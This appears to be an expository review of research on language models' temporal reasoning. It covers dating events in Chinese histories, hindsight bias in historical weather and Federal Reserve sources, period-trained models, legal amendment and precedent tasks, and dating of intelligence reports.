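Ancient texts often support only a range of dates, so the researchers scored the overlap between each answer and a range that experts had agreed on:

overlap = months in both ranges / months in either range,

with both counts added up over all the sentences in a case before dividing.

Suppose the experts place one event between March and June, and the system places it between May and August. The ranges share two months and together cover six. Both place a second event in October, which adds one month to each count. The overlap is (2 + 1)/(6 + 1), or 43%. If the system had placed the second event in September, the overlap would be 2/8, or 25%.

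This score can be low even when an answer is precise and correct. The experts gave a 28-month range for when Xiao He secured the government's maps and registers in the captured capital, so an answer that named the one correct month would score 1/28 for that sentence.

On six cases containing 244 dated sentences, AI Historian scored 86.2%, people working without AI scored 81.3%, and a model asked for all the dates in one prompt scored 17.1%. AI Historian took about 14 minutes, including three runs and a vote among them, and the people took 92 minutes.

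Lu and colleagues then repeated the test with five models. The table gives the overlap in percent, with the lowest and highest result among the models.

| Sentences | People | AI Historian | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| With direct clues to the date | 86.0 | 92.9–100 | 3.7–12.0 |
| Ambiguous, but within one biography | 99.3 | 86.5–100 | 27.3–34.6 |
| Linked across two biographies | 67.1 | 57.6–79.4 | 8.7–11.2 |

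Claude Opus 5 had the highest average over the six cases, at 90.7%, just ahead of the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash at 90.2%. These averages weight each case equally, whereas the 86.2% gives more weight to longer cases, so comparing them doesn't show that the newer run was better.

### Why links between biographies are hard

Sentences linked across biographies were the hardest for people and for AI Historian with each of the five models. In the main run, the system scored 71.2% on them and 100% on the others. It has to decide whether two passages describe the same event before it can use the date of one for the other, and a wrong match gives a wrong date that another chapter appears to support. The difficulty also depends on the texts. The best model scored 90% linking Liu Bang's biography to Xiao He's, but only 68% linking the biographies of the two rival commanders.

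The human scores are a weak baseline because only one person worked on each case. People scored higher on the ambiguous sentences than on those with direct clues, which probably reflects differences between the individuals more than the difficulty of the task.

The low score for a single prompt may reflect the difficulty of combining many judgements in one answer, but the date format may also contribute. In a separate test of 48 short questions, the model answered 69% correctly with plain prompts and 75% with prompts based on the system's stages, so it could evidently make many of the judgements one at a time. As for the date format, the reference answers have Liu Bang becoming King of Han in the year −205, which historians usually call 206 BC. Unless the prompt explained this numbering, a model could write −206, be a year out and score zero.

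All six cases come from three chapters of one work, in modern Chinese translation. Classical Chinese would probably be harder. The work was compiled about a century after the war, and its chapters are not independent sources, so their agreement on a date may only show that the compiler was consistent. A historian working with letters or newspapers by different writers would also have to decide which source to believe when two conflict, and the test does not cover that.

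The system has since processed 75 texts about figures from Chinese, Japanese and Korean history and the early history of computing. It found 775 possible links between texts, but treated only 91 as strong enough to affect dates and left the other 684 for people to check. A historian using such a timeline can therefore expect most cross-references to be suggestions.

For the recovery after Pengcheng, the timeline places the regrouping at the front next to the recruitment in the rear. It does not show how much each contributed, which Lu and colleagues present as a question for historians. They did not test whether a model given the timeline would answer that question well. The model could still use the causal shortcuts that appeared in stories told backwards, or attribute the victory to whichever event came just before it.

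### Five centuries of weather reports

Knowledge of later events can also distort how a model interprets a single source. Climate historians turn old descriptions of the weather into a monthly temperature index from −3 to +3, which measures how cold or warm a month was for its location. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, asked six models to do the same for 702 quotations from 1500 to 2000, mostly in German, and compared the models' scores with those of experts. The table gives the average difference for three of the models. A positive number means the model scored the months warmer, on average, than the experts did.

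| Period | Quotations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1599 | 60 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.68 |
| 1600–1699 | 60 | −0.28 | −0.78 | −0.70 |
| 1700–1799 | 60 | −0.27 | −0.33 | −0.48 |
| 1800–1849 | 60 | +0.46 | +0.30 | −0.02 |
| 1850–1899 | 60 | +0.60 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| 1900–1949 | 253 | +1.01 | +0.59 | +0.20 |
| 1950–2000 | 149 | +0.81 | +0.21 | −0.52 |

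All six models scored the oldest reports too cold, and their bias shifted towards warmer scores for later reports, although this shift partly reversed after 1950. On a straight-line fit, the bias rose least for Claude, at 0.13 points per century, and most for Gemini, at 0.34. At that rate, Gemini would score a month in 1950 about 1.4 points warmer than a month in 1550 that the experts scored the same.

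Creanga and Dinu suspected that the models were drawing on their knowledge that the world has warmed. To test whether the models inferred the period from dates in the text, they removed four-digit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" and ran four models again. The trend hardly changed, going from 0.34 to 0.35 points per century for Gemini and staying at about 0.12 or 0.13 for Claude. They conclude that the models mostly apply a present-day assumption whatever the period of the text.

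That conclusion doesn't quite fit the pattern, because an assumption applied equally to every text would shift all the scores by a similar amount rather than produce a trend. To lean cold for 1550 and warm for 1920, a model must be able to estimate roughly when a text was written, and old spellings such as "schney" for "Schnee" (snow) remained after the dates were removed. The models may therefore have inferred the period from the language and adjusted their scores to match what they had learned about the climate of that time. If so, later knowledge still affected the scores, but removing the dates would not be expected to prevent that.

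The language itself might also be the cause. "Severe frost" may have meant something different to a chronicler in 1550 than to a journalist in 1950. Creanga and Dinu mention this possibility but did not test it, and they did not ask people to score the same quotations under the same conditions.

### A small bias that averaging does not remove

The year of a report accounts for only about 1% to 5% of the variation in the models' errors. Most individual errors have other causes, and they can be far larger than the trend. Gemini was off by 1.7 points on average for the twentieth-century reports, almost twice the error of a simple program that works from word frequencies. It gave a report of an ice jam in January 1942 a score of +2.5, while the experts had given it −3.

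The trend hardly matters for a single report, but it matters more when a historian averages hundreds of reports to compare centuries, because random errors largely cancel out and the trend remains. An explanation such as "harvests improved because winters became milder" could be based partly on warming that the model added.

The size of the trend is uncertain because the sample changes in 1900. Creanga and Dinu chose equal numbers of cold, neutral and warm months for each earlier period, but reused an existing, unbalanced set for the twentieth century. If a model rates extreme months too close to the middle of the scale, a different mix of months can change its average error even if the model treats every period the same way. However, the change of sample cannot explain the whole trend, because the average error of each of the six models rose by 0.6 to 1.0 points between the sixteenth century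 and 1850–1899, within the balanced part of the sample.

Showing Gemini three similar quotations with their expert scores reduced its average error from about 1.7 to 1.4 points. The comparison across centuries used prompts without examples, so it is unclear whether adding examples would also flatten the trend. A historian could check by having an expert score a few reports from each period and comparing those scores with the model's.

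### Remembering how the economy turned out

Models may also have learned in training how the events in a source turned out. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, studied this with statements and minutes of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee since 2000. A model given a statement from 2021 may already have learned that inflation rose in 2022.

They first tested memory by giving models only the date of a quarter, without any documents, and asking whether the US economy had grown by more or less than 2% at an annual rate. The score was the probability that a model ranked a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing would score 0.5.

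Guessing is the wrong baseline because a model can beat it without knowing the answers. A model whose training text ended in 2011 still scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, presumably because its general expectations about dates happened to fit. The researchers therefore compared modern models with a series of small models, one for each year, and gave each question to a small model whose training had ended before the outcome. Six of seven modern models clearly did better than this series. They remembered which years had strong growth, but the researchers could not tell from the data whether they also remembered individual quarters.

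The researchers then used the models' readings of the documents to forecast growth. If memory had influenced those readings, the modern models' forecasts should have been suspiciously accurate. Their errors differed by only a few percent from those of the yearly series, but the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% to 13%. The effect could be absent or too small to detect with 50 quarters of data.

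It is therefore still unclear whether a model's memory of the outcome changes how it interprets a historian's sources. Forecasts are also an indirect measure of this, since that memory could leave a forecast unchanged and still lead the model to describe a policy as an obvious mistake.

### Writing as an army engineer in 1861

Another way to test whether models can set later knowledge aside is to ask them to write as somebody from the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* reports that prompting alone did not get GPT-4o to do this. The researchers asked it to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. Even when they gave it 20 examples, a program trained to date texts placed most of GPT-4o's continuations in the twenty-first century.

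After further training on passages from the period, GPT-4o mini produced text that fooled the program but not expert readers. The experts had to pick the authentic passage from a set that also included three written by models. Some passages covered subjects that people understood differently then, such as beriberi, which many blamed on a fungus rather than poor nutrition. The experts chose the authentic passage 56% of the time, the specially trained model's passage 30%, and the two ordinary models' passages a combined 14%. Random guessing would pick each passage 25% of the time.

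Readers had more trouble without an authentic passage for comparison. In an earlier round, three experts judged whether single passages were plausible or anachronistic for 1914. They agreed 79% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance, and often had to do extra research before deciding. A historian who checks a model's account only by reading it may therefore miss many anachronisms.

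Newer models do much better. *Chronologic* has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Some ask for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced, and others test facts, reasoning, or whether a model declines to answer what nobody could have known at the time. One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the perspective of a 1924 radio handbook. The correct answer is "insufficient information", because such antennas did not exist until the 1940s. The table gives scores out of 100. Authentic answers to the writing questions average 90 on this scale.

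| Model | Writing in a given setting | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, with the wrong setting | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 96.1 |

GPT-5.4 lost about 14 points on the writing questions when the researchers swapped the descriptions of author and date between questions. Models evidently use this information, so telling them who wrote a source and when should help.

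The remaining errors can be subtle enough that a check for late dates or modern words would miss them. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, was asked how a US Army engineer in 1861 might have answered someone who wondered whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones. It wrote that rifled guns were destined to do so and that large smooth-bore guns had a temporary role. The researchers rejected the answer because it "knows too much about the future". People were already discussing the possibility in 1861, but the answer was too certain for the period.

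The same certainty could distort a causal account. If a historian asked why the army kept buying smooth-bore guns, a model might answer that the army was slow to accept the inevitable. But a heavy smooth-bore gun could have been a sensible choice for an engineer who had to stop armoured ships at short range.

Reasoning models could often recognise such faults afterwards. When given one of their own weak answers and an authentic one, they chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. Having a model review its draft for hindsight may therefore help, although a historian usually has no authentic answer to compare with the draft.

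These tests measure how well a model imitates a period, not how well it explains events from the sources it is given. No one seems to have given models a set of dated historical sources, asked them for a causal account, and counted the causes or judgements that depend on later knowledge. One experimental design would compare the accounts of two equally capable models, only one of which could know the outcome.

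### Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models that should not know later events. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has about half as many parameters and was trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Similar models exist in other languages, including those in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which were trained only on Polish written before 1918.

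Later text is difficult to keep out, often because of the same dating problems found in ordinary collections. Library catalogues may date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes get through the filter. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such volumes. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the example of a 1925 book with an updated preface from a 1960 edition. Levine and colleagues found that modern programs for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War.

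Training the models to hold a conversation can also give them modern habits. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate Talkie's answers during this stage, and afterwards an early version answered in lists. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in the old source passages.

To measure how much models knew about later events, Luo and colleagues asked them about 1,744 historical events from before and after each model's cutoff. In the table, the lower percentage includes only answers with the correct year and details, and the higher one also includes answers with correct details but without the correct year.

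| Model | Last year of training text | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3 | 0.0–0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5 | 0.0–0.2 |

The low figures for later events partly reflect poor recall in general. TypewriterLM recalled at most a fifth of the events it was expected to, so its training data may also have contained later material that it could not reproduce. Luo and colleagues also point out that later social values could enter the training data without any recognisable fact.

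When *Chronologic* measured the probability that models assigned to authentic wording from the period, Talkie did better than the modern models tested. A more reliable version might help a historian judge whether a phrase or opinion was ordinary for its time, a use that does not depend on fluent answers. But Talkie scored only 32.9 for writing in the same benchmark, and it scored 22.6 on knowledge and reasoning, far below GPT-6 Astra. It would therefore be a poor choice for assembling a timeline from scattered chapters.

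Even a perfect cutoff removes hindsight only if it falls before the events being studied. Training text up to 1913 covers how the American Civil War ended and which guns succeeded, so a model trained on it can still read too much into an engineer's report from 1861. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this by using a separate model for each year, but those models have only about 1.5 billion parameters, and the series starts in 1999.

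## Legal work: amendments, overruled cases and case chronologies

A legal dispute has two chronologies, one of the facts and one of the law. If the crane's operator sued the managers, a lawyer would have to establish what happened and when, then find the rules and court decisions that applied on those dates.

Courts can apply outdated rules even when no language model is involved. In October 2019, a German administrative court banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium. It relied on noise limits that a newer regulation had replaced in September 2017, as Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) recount in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*. The ruling was later challenged because the stadium's building permit dated from November 2018, when the new regulation already allowed five more decibels.

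### The order of events in a complaint

*LexTime* (Barale, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can order the events in a case. It used 512 short extracts from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in US federal labour cases from 2020 to 2024. For each extract, a model had to classify a statement about the order of two events as true or false. Sometimes the text only implies one of the events. If an employee "returned from leave", for example, the leave must have started earlier.

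The models, from the Llama, GPT and Mistral families, were up to 10.5% more accurate on these extracts than on stories. They also did better with longer extracts. Their accuracy reached 80.8% when one event in a pair was implied and the other stated. An implied event is often a precondition of the stated one, which may make the order easier to infer.

Legal phrasing and nested clauses remained difficult for models. An invented example is "The company dismissed the operator, who had reported the crack that an inspector had found." The sentence mentions three events in reverse chronological order, so a model that follows the order of mention gets the sequence backwards.

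Cacioli, Cagliero and Tarasconi's *Exploring In-Context Learning Strategies for Temporal Ordering of Legal Events* tested newer models on the same questions in 2026. The table shows how accuracy, in percent, changed when the prompt included worked examples.

| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 84.0 | 82.7 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
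| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Devstral 2 | 72.7 | 78.1 | 79.6 |

Grok 4 had the best result, 85.3%, with three examples and high reasoning effort. Without either, it scored 1.3 points lower, a difference of about seven questions out of roughly 500, which may be due to chance. Devstral 2, a cheaper model, gained much more from the examples. Cacioli and colleagues compare Grok 4's result with the 80.8% that Barale and colleagues report in *LexTime*, but that figure covers only one type of event pair, so the improvement is uncertain.

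The models also made different kinds of errors. The published scores imply that Grok 4, when given no examples, rejected 23% of the true statements and accepted 9% of the false ones. Devstral 2 rejected only 8% of the true statements but accepted 47% of the false ones. A lawyer who used Devstral to check a draft chronology would miss many mistakes, while one who used Grok would spend time rechecking correct entries.

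In a harder version, the models had to choose whether one event came before, after or at the same time as the other. Claude scored highest, with 82.0% when given no examples. More reasoning effort made little difference in either version. Cacioli and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models know too little law. Some of the questions the models missed may also have debatable answers, which is hard to rule out without human scores on the same questions.

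Real case files are also less tidy than most tests. *LexKairos* (2026), another legal benchmark, uses only events with a full date and leaves at least a day between them, so each question has one correct order. Even with these restrictions, the models had trouble with legal time limits and with recalling when statutes applied.

### Counting a deadline

*Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) studies a rule that gives a dismissed British employee three months, beginning with the day of dismissal, to bring a claim. A crane operator dismissed on 3 June 2025 would have until 2 September. Time spent in compulsory conciliation does not count towards the three months. If the operator contacted the conciliation service on 1 July and received its certificate on 15 July, the deadline would be 14 days later, on 16 September.

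The researchers compared two ways of answering such questions, using seven rulings from six UK employment appeal judgments. In one, a model read the judgment and the statute and answered directly. In the other, an ordinary program calculated the deadline from dates that people had verified. The program agreed with the tribunal on six of the seven rulings.

The strongest model did the arithmetic correctly, but in two of its seven answers it gave a verdict that contradicted the calculation. Across three GPT models, this happened in six of 21 answers, and each time the model classed a late claim as timely. This error is more dangerous than the reverse, because someone who believes there is still time may not look for another remedy.

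When a model also had to extract the dates, the advantage of calculating separately became less clear. Zhyrko and colleagues made 427 new cases by changing the date of dismissal. On cases that both methods answered, the combined system was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for direct answering. But the combined system declined to answer a third of the cases. If those count as errors, it scored 60.4%, compared with 64.6% for direct answering.

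On contracts, the system almost never miscounted the days. Its errors came from starting the period from the wrong event, so a lawyer using such a system should check the starting event before the arithmetic.

### A 1914 case and a 1925 case

In US law, a court decision can bind later courts as a precedent until a later court overrules it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of overruling and overruled Supreme Court cases. They gave models the full text of the overruling decision, typically about 17,600 words, and asked three questions:

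- Which case or cases did this decision overrule?
- Did this decision overrule the named older case? The right answer is always "true".
- Did the older case overrule this decision? The right answer is always "false", because a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet.

For the last two questions, the models could also answer "unknown". The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reverse |
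|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8 | 11.9 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |

An answer to the first question had to name every overruled case. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions, so a model that named only one got no credit.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave one chronologically impossible answer, that *Garland v. Washington* (1914) overruled *Miles v. Graham* (1925). *Garland* actually overruled a case from 1896, and its text does not mention *Miles*. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models handle simple chronology but can get it wrong in harder tasks.

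The two perfect scores came from other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weakens the contrast. Flash-Lite still rejected 92% of the reversed claims, so it could usually recognise an impossible order when asked about one directly. But one impossible answer is not enough to tell how often it made this mistake.

A model could also score 100% on the reversed question by always answering "false". GPT-5 confirmed most of the true overrulings, so it was not doing this. Qwen3 confirmed almost none, so its score of 97.5% is weak evidence that it compared the dates.

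The ability to name the overruled case also varied with the age of the decision.

| Model | 1810–1881 (17 pairs) | 1882–1953 (65 pairs) | 1954–2025 (154 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 54 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 72 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 25 | 39 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the trend to old legal language and to training data that consists mostly of modern texts. The drop is clear for GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 may also have learned in training which cases well-known modern decisions overruled, so it didn't need to find them in the text. Asking the same questions without providing the decisions would show how many it can answer from training alone.

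### Naming a case but not confirming it

Some of the very low scores probably reflect the prompt more than the models' reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the overruled cases for 173 decisions, but confirmed only 100 overrulings when the question supplied the name. So for at least 73 decisions, it could find the answer but did not confirm it. It answered "unknown" 131 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash likewise failed to confirm answers it could find for at least 64 decisions.

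Confirming an answer should be easier than finding it, so the option of answering "unknown" seems to have made these models too cautious. But GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times. It wrongly answered "false" 55 times, and those errors look more like failures to find or understand the relevant passage.

Qwen3's scores are harder to explain. It correctly named only five of the 236 earlier cases, even though the decisions state that they overrule them and Qwen3 was near the top of a ranking for long documents at the time. The cause could be a technical problem, such as cut-off text, or an unsuitable prompt. The study used one wording for each question and did not test these possibilities, so its lowest scores should not count as measurements of legal reasoning.

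Lawyers also often face the opposite task of finding out whether a later decision overruled an old one. The old decision cannot contain that information, so they have to consult a record of later changes.

### When the amendment record has a gap

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested how LLM judges, which are models that check another model's answers, use such a record. The documents were internet standards called RFCs, which can stand in for amended laws because their publisher records exactly which standard replaced which. The researchers had first tried Indian rules on rooftop solar power, but people disagreed with the answer key on 18 of 60 candidate cases.

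Each question asked which document specified something on a given date. The table illustrates the four types of answer with RFC 6312, published in July 2011, and RFC 6342, which replaced it a month later.

| Type | Question date | Document in the answer | Should the judge object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1 October 2026 | RFC 6312 | Yes |
| Control | 1 October 2026 | RFC 6342 | No |
| Date control | Before RFC 6342 existed | RFC 6312 | No |
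| Decoy | After an update | A different old standard, which a newer one changed but did not replace | No |

A date control identifies a judge that objects to old documents regardless of the question date. In an early trial, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls. A decoy identifies a judge that objects whenever a newer document on the same subject exists. The four judges in the main test made almost no errors on the date controls, but each wrongly objected to six to nine of the 48 decoys.

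The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. When they also saw a correct line from the amendment record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48.

The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these faults each judge caught.

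| Judge | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Same record, labelled unverified | Same record, with a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The same happened when Shah and colleagues removed a second random selection of replacements, and Gemini's score fell from 22 to 4. The errors would be easy to overlook because Gemini passed all 23 of the faults it missed without comment. The wording "No replacement recorded" was true of the record, but it lowered the scores almost as much as "in force".

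Trusting the record was reasonable, since nothing in the prompt suggested it had gaps. It also helped with the decoys, where three judges no longer made any false objections. A warning about gaps restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back most of the false objections. Those judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, instead of weighing the two for each document.

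Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts. When the researchers added an option to report that the record and the texts disagreed, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, while no other judge used it more than three times. The researchers tested only one wording of the option, but such an option is easy to add.

Real amendments may be harder to catch. A new internet standard usually repeats much of the summary of the one it replaces, but an amending law can look very different from the law it changes. Gemma caught 29 of 33 replacements with nearly the same title as the old standard, but only 2 of 15 with a different title. The test also covers only whole-document replacements, while many legal amendments change a single clause. The researchers removed replacements at random, whereas a real record is more likely to lack the latest amendments.

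### Applying amendments to an old text

Legislatures often publish an amendment as a set of instructions, such as "replace 3,000 with 5,000", and somebody has to apply them to the existing text. Lawyers call this consolidation. According to *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (Silber, 2023), only the original text and its successive amendments are authentic in France, and the consolidated version has no legal value.

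Germany has no official archive of past consolidated versions of its federal laws, although its courts need these versions. A criminal court may need two, because it must compare the law at the time of the offence with the law at sentencing and apply the milder one.

Prior and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini apply 908 amendments to four German codes, one at a time. They also tested it on 117 chains of several amendments applied in sequence, scoring only the final text. The table gives the share of results that matched the reference text exactly.

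| Code | Single amendments | Chains | Average amendments per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 76% | 29% | 2.5 |
| Civil | 59% | 56% | 2.1 |
| Commercial | 53% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Income tax | 30% | 2% | 3.2 |
| All four | 50% | 21% | 2.8 |

An early mistake in a chain can make later amendments impossible to apply. If the first amendment inserts a limit of 10,000 euros and the second changes the words "10,000 euros", a model that missed the first has nothing to change. Multiplying the single-amendment success rates over chains of these lengths gives about 21%, so accumulated errors are enough to explain the low average. However, the results for individual codes vary around that estimate, and there were only nine civil-law chains.

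Textual similarity scores were much higher, from 93% to 99%, but they are misleading here. A statute that still says 3,000 euros instead of 5,000 is almost identical to the correct text but states the wrong rule. A legal expert examined 100 results that did not exactly match the correct text. In 27, the meaning was effectively unchanged, and in 24 the effect was limited or technical. Another 36 materially changed the rule, and 12 made a major change, such as one affecting people's rights. If that sample is typical, about a quarter of the single amendments produced a text with a material error.

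Extracting the amendments from multi-column PDFs introduced some of the errors, especially in tax law, so the model was not responsible for every mistake. The researchers mention a Japanese program from 2008 that reached 99.47% accuracy on well-structured files with only 16 text patterns, and a Greek one that initially reached 37.1% on inconsistent PDFs. The quality of the source files may therefore matter as much as the method. GPT-4.1-mini is also a small, older model, and newer ones would probably do better.

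Retroactive amendments cause a different problem, because the text that applied on a given day differs from the text anyone could have read that day. The researchers excluded five official gazettes containing amendments that took effect before their publication.

Prior and colleagues recommend treating automatically consolidated laws as drafts that an expert must check. Even when given a correct text, a model may fall back on what it learned in training. *BLT* (2023) put slightly amended sections of US law in the prompt and asked for one of them. Claude 2.1 returned the old wording in 17 of 1,000 cases.

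### The law on the day of the facts

A system that has every version of a law must still choose the right one, and a legal question often gives only the date of the facts. In an example from *Asking For An Old Friend* by Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017, although a judge is available to authorise it. The order was unlawful at the time, but an amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 allowed the police to order such samples themselves. A model that applies the current law would therefore wrongly conclude that the order was lawful.

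The table shows results for 113 German questions of this kind, each about one amended provision. For the "filtered versions" columns, a program found the date in the question and let the model see only provisions that were valid on that date. The ranges come from two search methods.

| Model | Right outcome, no documents | Right outcome, web search | Right outcome, filtered versions | Right reasoning, filtered versions |
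|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% | 49–53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 45–48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% | 26–34% |

Filtering by date gave the best results for all three models. Web search was less reliable. It scored 20 to 24 points lower on questions about law from before late October 2014 than on questions about later law. Search engines probably favour current versions of a statute.

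Many questions ask whether something was lawful, so a model can guess the outcome. This may explain why the reasoning scores are so much lower. The scores without documents are also hard to interpret, because the models were instructed to rely only on the legal texts supplied, but none were supplied. Claude declined to answer 25 of the 113 questions.

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) found a much larger difference in French tax law, where values change often. The standard corporate tax rate, for example, fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. Eleven models answered 209 questions about less familiar tax figures. They averaged 3.0% without documents, 2.7% with the current version of the right article, and 98.3% when a program searched for the articles and selected the version in force on the question date.

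The two low scores result mostly from how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped any question that a model had answered correctly without documents in four attempts, and kept almost none whose answer still appeared in the current law, so the scores do not show how often models get tax questions wrong. The 98.3% is more informative, because it shows that models can read the right figure once they have the right version.

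That result, though, comes from easy conditions. Each question stated its date, and 84% also gave the article number. The official database supplies the start and end dates of each version, which separate amendments would not. Without those dates, versions can be hard to tell apart. In one example from *VersionRAG*, two versions of a schedule to a British law are about 105 kilobytes each and differ in a single paragraph.

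Results from real disputes suggest that using the wrong version of a law often makes less difference. *NitiBench+* (2026) gives 13 models either the current text or the text in force at the time, then compares their verdicts with those of Thai courts.

| Law cited in the case | Agreement with the court, current text | Agreement with the court, text in force |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60.9% | 61.2% |
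| Amended | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Repealed | 53.9% | 58.4% |

Using the right version of the law improved agreement by only 1.6 points for amended sections and 4.5 points for repealed ones. Many amendments do not affect the point in dispute, so the verdict stays the same. But using the current text lowered a separate legal reasoning score nearly twice as much in cases where the relevant rule had changed as it did for amended sections in general. A lawyer has to look at both versions to tell whether the relevant rule changed.

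## Intelligence analysis: what was known, and when

Intelligence analysts have to judge a situation while reports about it are still coming in. The reports may arrive in a different order from the events, and a new report may correct an older one or merely repeat it. If a judgement proves wrong, reviewers may later ask what the analysts could have known at the time. They need to know when each report reached the analysts as well as when the events took place. Few experiments have tested language models on these problems with intelligence reports, so much of the evidence comes from other fields.

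### Three reports about a base

Suppose that an analyst has to judge whether missile launchers are at a border base. The example is invented.

| Report | Event date | Document date | Reached the analyst | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 1 March | 3 March | 4 March | Launchers are at the base |
| Partner's summary | 1 March, but not stated | 18 March | 18 March | Launchers are at the base |
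| Satellite report | 10 March | 12 March | 19 March | The base is empty |

The summary comes from an allied agency that read the agent's report and repeated it without giving the source or the date of the sighting, so on 18 March the analyst seems to have fresh confirmation that the launchers are there. The satellite report arrives a day later but has an earlier document date than the summary, so a reader who trusts the newest document will think the launchers stayed or came back. The satellite image is the latest evidence by event date, and it suggests that the launchers had left by 10 March.

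The repetition can also make the analyst too confident about the original sighting. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds that the launchers were there on 1 March, and a reported sighting is four times as likely if they were there as if they were not. The agent's report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second, independent sighting would raise them to 16 to 1, or 94%. But the partner would have repeated the agent's report whether or not it was true, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

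A model that counts documents instead of sightings would make the same mistake. To avoid it, the model has to work out whether one report depends on the other. Recognising that both reports concern the same event, which was already hard in Min and colleagues' news timelines, would not be enough. If two agents had each seen the launchers on 1 March, their reports would also concern the same event, but they would support each other.

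### Which dates US analysts must give

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for citing sources in finished assessments. The main ones are in ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which FAS's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, dates to 22 January 2015. Each citation must give the date the source was issued, published or posted. If an analyst doesn't know when something appeared online, the citation gives the date of access instead, which is a collection date. Collection dates misled smaller models in Oh and colleagues' tests.

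None of these dates shows when the reported event happened. A separate rule requires a short description of the source if its information is significantly older than its publication. The directive does not define "significantly". The two days between the agent's sighting and report might not count, but the 17 days between the sighting and the partner's summary probably would.

Analysts should also cite the most original source suitable for their purpose. In the invented case, this would mean citing the agent's report rather than the summary, but an analyst can do that only after discovering where the summary came from. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to explain which sources corroborate or contradict one another. The rules cover finished US assessments, so an allied agency's summary need not follow them.

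A companion directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to state whether their major judgements differ from those already published, and to explain what new information or reasoning led to the current ones. Recurrent products such as daily crisis reports need only mention changes. A model that reads a month of daily reports must therefore carry each judgement forward until a later report changes it.

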